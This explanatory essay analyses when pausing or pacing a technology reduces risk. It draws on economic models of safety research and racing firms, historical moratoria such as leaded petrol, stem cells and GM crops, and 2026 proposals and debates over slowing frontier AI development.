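If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes more than 30 months and no policy can meet both the limit on risk and the limit on delay. If the permitted delay were only six months, the minimum productivity would rise to about 72 percent. A few months of lead over a rival can therefore determine whether the limit on risk is achievable.

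Gan also describes a policy that works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. For the first 12 months, developers use all their computing power for safety research. They then follow the full-speed path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. At 69 percent of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

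Customers would get no service for 30 months under this policy. Gan estimates the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of service, assuming full service resumes afterwards. A company that had to earn money in the meantime might not survive to resume service. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder policy with 7.5 months of pure safety research would reduce that value by 4.1 percent. Gan does not know whether any policy would work for values between 57 and 69 percent.

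The limit on risk also makes it important not to start too late. At full speed, the hazard passes the limit in month 13, and no later pause can undo that. In practice, regulators would have to estimate the hazard, and nobody knows how to do that accurately. They might also have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so a company could technically follow the rules while learning much less about safety than the model assumes.

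### Harm that is growing fast

A small delay matters more when the harm it allows is growing. Suppose a vaccine would end an epidemic in which one person dies this week and deaths double every week. Over a ten-week delay, 1,023 people would die, compared with ten if deaths stayed at this week's level. An eleventh week of delay would roughly double the total. For a disease that has killed the same number of people every week for two years, another week adds about 1 percent to the total.

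This is one reason the earlier estimates of the value of faster COVID-19 vaccines depend so much on the state of the pandemic. Growth in infections also has to stop at some point, for instance when most people have become immune. Someone who projects a weekly doubling too far ahead will overestimate the harm from delay, so the best evidence is the trend in infections close to the vaccine's expected date.

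Fast growth can also make it urgent to regulate a technology. In the example of the program that recognises people by their walk, suppose the number of cameras doubles every year. Legislators who act one year sooner have half as many cameras to deal with, and probably fewer companies that will lose money from the law. Once almost every street has a camera, another year's delay adds few cameras, although people still lose their privacy during that year.

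### Decisions that are about to become hard to reverse

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it has become slow and expensive.

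Collingridge's dilemma suggests that delay is most valuable just before a decision becomes hard to reverse, if people are about to learn something that could change it. Suppose that releasing a gene drive into a wild population is worth 100 if it works and −1,000 if it damages the ecosystem, and that the chance of damage is 8 percent. Releasing it now has an expected value of 12, so it seems worth doing. But if a trial that ends next month will reliably reveal the damage, so that the release can be cancelled, and waiting reduces the value by 1, then waiting has an expected value of 91.

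Waiting a month would be worth much less if people could reverse the release. If they could detect the damage and remove the gene drive for a total loss of 5, releasing it now would have an expected value of 91.6, slightly more than waiting. If the trial were uninformative, waiting would lose 1 and gain nothing.

Leaded petrol shows how a well-timed pause can fail. Sales began in the United States in 1923. After several refinery workers died from exposure to the additive, the manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while an expert committee appointed by the Surgeon General studied the danger to the public. After several months of study, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that harm might appear with longer and wider use. Sales resumed in 1926. Governments began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in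 2021.

The pause came while a ban would still have been fairly easy, but it was too short for scientists to detect slow poisoning. A slightly longer pause would probably not have helped unless they had used it to look for long-term effects. Some effects appear only once many people use a technology, so delaying its use also delays the evidence. In that case, a limited release may be better than waiting, because people can observe the effects while most of the population can still do without the technology.

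Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason to make technologies easier to reverse, which would reduce the need for delays. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports "building the brakes", which means preparing now to hold back AI development if stronger evidence shows this is necessary. The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement asked for something similar. A month of warning will be much more useful to governments if they have already built the ability to stop AI development.

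### When a small shift matters little

A small shift in timing has little effect if the technology won't be used until something else happens. For example, finishing an AI safety method a month sooner does not help if nobody will use it until the next system is trained.

A small change in timing also matters little near the best date, where V stops rising and starts to fall. In the earlier example, where the best wait before launching superintelligence is about three years, missing the best date by a month reduces life expectancy by only about eight days, out of 1,159 years. Missing the date by a year reduces it by about three years. People who roughly agree on the best date therefore don't need to argue about the exact month, unless a test result or a rival's launch is due that month.

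When a technology's effects are steady and easy to reverse, having it a month sooner adds about one month of its benefits or harms. That matters a lot if the technology saves thousands of lives a month, but it does not change the long-run future. A shift in timing may also have large effects that nobody can predict. If making a discovery a year earlier is equally likely to prevent a disaster or cause one of the same size, the year could matter enormously and still give us no reason to hurry or wait.

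Finally, a change in timing matters little if it doesn't last. If a researcher delays one step by a month, colleagues may make up the time at the next step, and if a company pauses, its rivals may continue developing the technology.

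## When a short delay is cancelled, extended or turned into a refusal

In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily among mammals. The pause lasted a year. A delay can also turn out shorter than planned, because rivals carry on or the people who paused speed up afterwards. Anyone who supports a delay of a month or a year therefore needs a reason to think it will last about that long.

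### Two companies that would both rather stop

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would also prefer that. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why companies with such preferences might still race.

In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever, but the risk disappears once both have stopped.

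If one firm has stopped, the other gains by continuing as long as another year of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of disaster. While the risk is low, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once it is high, each wants to stop if the other does. Axios compared the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each would continue even if the other stopped.

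If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by the time the hazard has risen to match the gain in profits, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and stop too. But this can be very late. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year. If getting ahead wins no customers from the rival, both firms stop after a year, and the formulas imply a 22 percent chance of disaster before then. If getting ahead does win customers, they can continue for 3.5 years, and the chance rises to 78 percent. The firms accept these odds because they lose only their own profits in a disaster.

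Slow detection makes this worse, because a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection takes long enough, both firms may race until disaster, since neither gains by being the only one to stop. When detection is fast, they stop later than they would with perfect information, and the extra time is roughly proportional to the average detection time.

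In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Under these assumptions, endless racing can continue only if detection takes more than 15 years on average. So if each firm knows that the other is rational, even very slow monitoring would be enough to prevent endless racing in this example.

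Monitoring has to be much better if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. If both are willing to stop, one could go first and hope that the other follows, or they could stop together on an agreed date. The firm that goes first loses less when detection is fast. But fast detection also means that a firm loses less by cheating on an agreed date and working until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for proof, both will keep working, because neither will ever get it.

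The table shows the result in the same example when each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average time to detect a stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Both stop immediately, or both race until disaster |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Both race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Going first is worthwhile, so firms willing to stop may do so, and more trust makes this likelier |

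Cutting the detection time from three years to one would therefore remove the only good outcome, and cutting it further to three months would make a good outcome possible again. With these numbers, this reversal happens only if each firm believes there is between about a 7 and 12 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Below about 5 percent, no detection speed is enough to make a good outcome possible. If the yearly hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the range from the same formulas is 34 to 42 percent, because racing is then less dangerous and a firm needs more trust in its rival before it will stop racing.

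The result is a reason to be wary of half-measures in monitoring, but not a good argument against monitoring. The result also depends on firms being unable to restart. A real company can resume if its rival doesn't follow, which makes pausing first less risky. But because the company can resume, its rival may not believe the pause will last.

### Making up lost time

The companies that pause may also recover some of the lost time themselves. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone uses it for research, and research speed grows with the square root of computing power. Development takes 18 months without a pause. If developers stop capability research for the first 12 months and then resume it at their usual allocation, the equations imply that they finish after about 23 months rather than 30. The year's pause delays the final system by only 5.2 months,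 and a one-month pause at the start delays it by 11 days.

Time lost to a late pause is much harder to make up. If the 12-month pause begins in month 17, the final system arrives 11.5 months late. Gan finds that an early pause can still be better for safety, but someone who mainly wants the system to arrive later gets much more delay from a late one.

All this assumes that companies keep buying chips. If investors expected a long pause, they might fund fewer data centres, which would leave less spare computing power afterwards. But companies that can still sell their existing models will probably keep buying. The AI Futures Project worries that if an international agreement collapsed, developers could use a large stock of unused chips for a very fast takeoff. Christiano made a similar argument about delayed investment in language models.

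There is little direct evidence about AI, because the known pauses have lasted only weeks. A foreign rival could also catch up during a pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans halted, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms and would slow down too. The one-year estimate is a judgement, and it would be too high if Chinese companies depended less on American work than the group thinks.

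### Three restrictions and how they ended

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. Research with state or private money remained legal.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by counting later papers that cited the field's founding work. They compared American papers with foreign ones, and stem-cell research with RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that was about as new but wasn't covered by the limits. These comparisons help separate the policy's effect from those of other changes in American science. They found that American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered,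 led by scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators.

If American output was 40 percent below its expected level for two years, and Americans would otherwise have done half the world's work, the field lost about five months of research. The restriction lasted much longer, more than seven years. California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, which replaced some of the missing funding. Congress twice voted to relax the limits, but Bush vetoed both bills, and the limits remained until President Obama lifted them in March 2009.

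The US funding pause on gain-of-function research had a clearer purpose, which was to give officials time to assess the risks and write a policy. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, officials stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health later let ten continue, which left eight projects on influenza and three on MERS paused.

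The pause ended in December 2017, after just over three years, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. No one seems to have estimated its effect on research as carefully as was done for stem cells. Laboratories with other sources of money could continue, but it is unclear how much work moved to them. The pause did not settle the question, and in May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written a new policy.

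The European Union's moratorium on genetically modified crops had no legal basis of its own. Approvals stopped after October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block new ones until there were rules for labelling and tracing the products. Those rules came into force in 2004, and the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for import that May.

By then much of the research had gone. A 2003 study by the Commission's research centre found that applications for field trials had fallen by about three quarters since 1998 and most of the companies it surveyed had cancelled projects. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Farmers in the EU still grow only one modified crop, a maize approved in 1998, and most member states have used a 2015 law to keep it out of all or part of their territory.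 The EU does import large amounts of modified soya for animal feed. The governments met their stated condition, but for cultivation the delay became something close to a refusal.

The stem-cell case is fairly good evidence that researchers can recover from a restriction while it is still in force, if they have other funding and a reason to stay. European crop companies had less reason to stay, because even an approved crop faced hostile shoppers and further national bans. Public opposition might have kept most modified crops out of Europe even without the moratorium, so the moratorium may not have caused the whole decline.

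How long a restriction lasts also depends on what happens if nobody makes a decision. Suppose a divided government has a 20 percent chance of agreeing on anything in a given year. A one-year restriction that expires unless the government agrees to renew it lasts 1.25 years on average. If the restriction instead continues until the government agrees to lift it, it lasts five years on average, even though everyone holds the same opinions as in the first case.

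### Waiting in order to learn

The gain-of-function pause was supposed to give officials time to learn about the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model when such waiting is worthwhile. They assume that a new technology might be dangerous and that some sectors that adopt it may be unable to give it up afterwards. In their main model, people become more confident that the technology is safe simply because time passes without bad news.

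In a simplified version, a sector would gain 1 a year from the technology, which has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, there is a 10 percent chance each year that people discover this. Half of the sectors using it at that point will be unable to stop, and will lose 2 a year from then on. Gains and losses both grow by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 5 percent.

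The permanent loss is worth 2/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 67. Let p be the current probability that the technology is dangerous. Using it for one year has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 67 × p, or about 3.3p, which is less than the gain of 1 only if p is below 30 percent. Without bad news, p falls to 30 percent after about eight years, so the sector should wait until then. A sector that would lose only 1 a year can start immediately. The best adoption is therefore gradual, with the safest uses first.

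Faster growth can be a reason to wait longer if the damage grows with the technology. At 4 percent growth a year, the permanent loss is worth 200, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and the wait rises to about 21 years.

Joshua Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that people discover harms only by using the technology. Waiting then teaches them nothing, so in the example p would stay at 50 percent and the eight-year wait would never end. Gans finds that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. A sensible compromise in the example would be for a few sectors to start early while the rest wait for the results.

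In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans also finds that it usually works better to make companies pay once harm has appeared than to restrict research in advance. By then a regulator knows which technology did the damage, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to avoid causing harm. But this approach fails if no one survives to sue, and it works badly when the damage is more than a company can pay for. If a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $100 million.

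Regulators often know less than the developer about what the developer is learning. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for rules that work tolerably well however that learning happens. The rule with the best guarantee leaves research untaxed up to a fixed limit and stops it there. Below the limit, the developer has every reason to respond to bad news. Without a firm limit, a developer who keeps receiving weak good news might always find it just worthwhile to continue. If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the limit as the evidence changes. Gan describes the 2026 version of the result as support for an adaptive speed limit. Such a limit turns out to be a delay if the regulator later finds good reason to raise it, and a refusal if the evidence never improves.

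Much of the dispute over AI depends on where the evidence will come from. During a pause on building stronger models, people can still learn about misaligned behaviour by experimenting on existing ones. But effects on jobs or politics may appear only after wide use, as the slow harm from leaded petrol did.

### Proposals to pace AI

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, whereas current models are much more informative. He also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. This is close to Bostrom's idea of a safety windfall, but Amodei wants the extra time to come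 before the most dangerous systems exist.

His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

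Pacing on this plan means that companies keep training but take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the evaluators would shorten the time it takes to detect a company that is racing. Their model suggests that detection should be fast from the start, especially if the companies barely trust each other.

On 30 November Amodei followed this by proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, one possible limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, and the government could block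 models it considered unsafe.

A fixed wait slows fast development most. If each generation of models depends on help from the one before, a 90-day wait makes a one-year development cycle a quarter longer and a one-month cycle four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project sets out four options for the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which the group sees as a stopgap until better rules are ready. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. A second option is to reserve, for example, 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. The research results would be published so that a company would gain little by disguising capability research as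 safety work. A third would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group's preferred option, if regulators can do it well, is to limit the risk each company may cause, such as to 1 percent a month.

Two companies have also delayed their own work. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it built new safeguards. In November Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

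| Measure | What comes later | What ends the delay | If that never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Use of a new model to build the next one | The calendar | Does not apply |
| Amodei's safety thresholds | More capable models | Meeting the thresholds | A refusal of those models |
| AI Futures Project's pause | Any stronger model, even for internal use | Other rules being ready | A refusal of stronger models, while existing ones stay on sale |
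| Its shares of computing power | Every later model | Government changes the shares | Progress stays slow |
| Its nine-month rule | Use of each new model for AI research | The calendar | Does not apply |
| Its limit on risk | Any step that assessors find too risky | Lower estimates of risk | A refusal of those steps |
| Company pauses | The company's next model or release | The company's own decision | The company drops the model, but rivals can build one |

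How strict the conditions are can matter more than whether people call the rule a delay. The AI Futures Project admits that 1 percent a month is enormously high compared with aviation, where the American regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Probably no AI developer could show today that it met a standard like that. The same rule with a stricter limit would therefore work as a ban, possibly a permanent one. An earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, would also let developers resume only after reaching safety thresholds.

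Amodei accepts that safety could in principle require refusing to develop AI. He thinks AI can be built safely, but says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But one company's refusal would delay AI only slightly, for the same reasons that a pause by one company would.

Under the AI Futures Project's domestic options, the United States could also informally end the delay early by speeding up again if China were about to take the lead. The group thinks domestic pacing can gain at most about a year, while international agreements might gain decades. Domestic pacing is therefore less likely than an international agreement to turn into a refusal, and more likely to be cancelled.

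### The case against pacing

Many opponents think a slowdown would give the lead to a rival. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If the winner would gain lasting power over everyone else, even a small chance of losing the lead is a serious drawback. The United States might keep its lead through a short pause if China really needs a year to catch up. The objection is much stronger against a long pause by one country, and Amodei himself says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

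Chinese critics see the same proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called it a "Cold War tactic". Amodei does want to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking an agreement on safety. Those restrictions may preserve the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but they make it harder for China to believe that the slowdown is meant for everyone's safety.

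Others distrust the people calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. The investor David Sacks also questioned Amodei's motives, The Indian Express reports. In June, Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, on condition that the leading companies took part and compliance was proven. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

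The suspicion is reasonable, because a leader could gain from rules that froze everyone's position. The six-week delay is some evidence against it, because the delay sets back only Anthropic. Neither point shows whether slower progress would be safer. Karpf's objection is best understood as a reason to let outsiders decide when a delay starts and ends.

Supporters of light regulation worry about lost innovation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wants rules that deal with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Slower innovation does real harm, as Amodei also acknowledges. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, replies that most signatories of the employees' letter want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents expect it to, but want to avoid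 a sudden acceleration far beyond that. If he is right, the two sides disagree partly about how fast AI will advance without limits, and a speed limit set above the opponents' own forecasts should block little of the progress they expect.

Some people also oppose pacing because they think it is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence permanently, answered Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reports. Casar sees it as a flaw in the plan that a company might one day meet the safety threshold.

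Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Proposals before the new Congress range from mandatory off switches to bans on superintelligence. But Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

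Londono expects that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. An override takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A pacing law could be just as hard to repeal under a later divided government. Congress could keep the delay from accidentally becoming a refusal by giving the law an expiry date, but the limits would then lapse if a future Congress could not agree to renew them, even if AI had become more dangerous by then.
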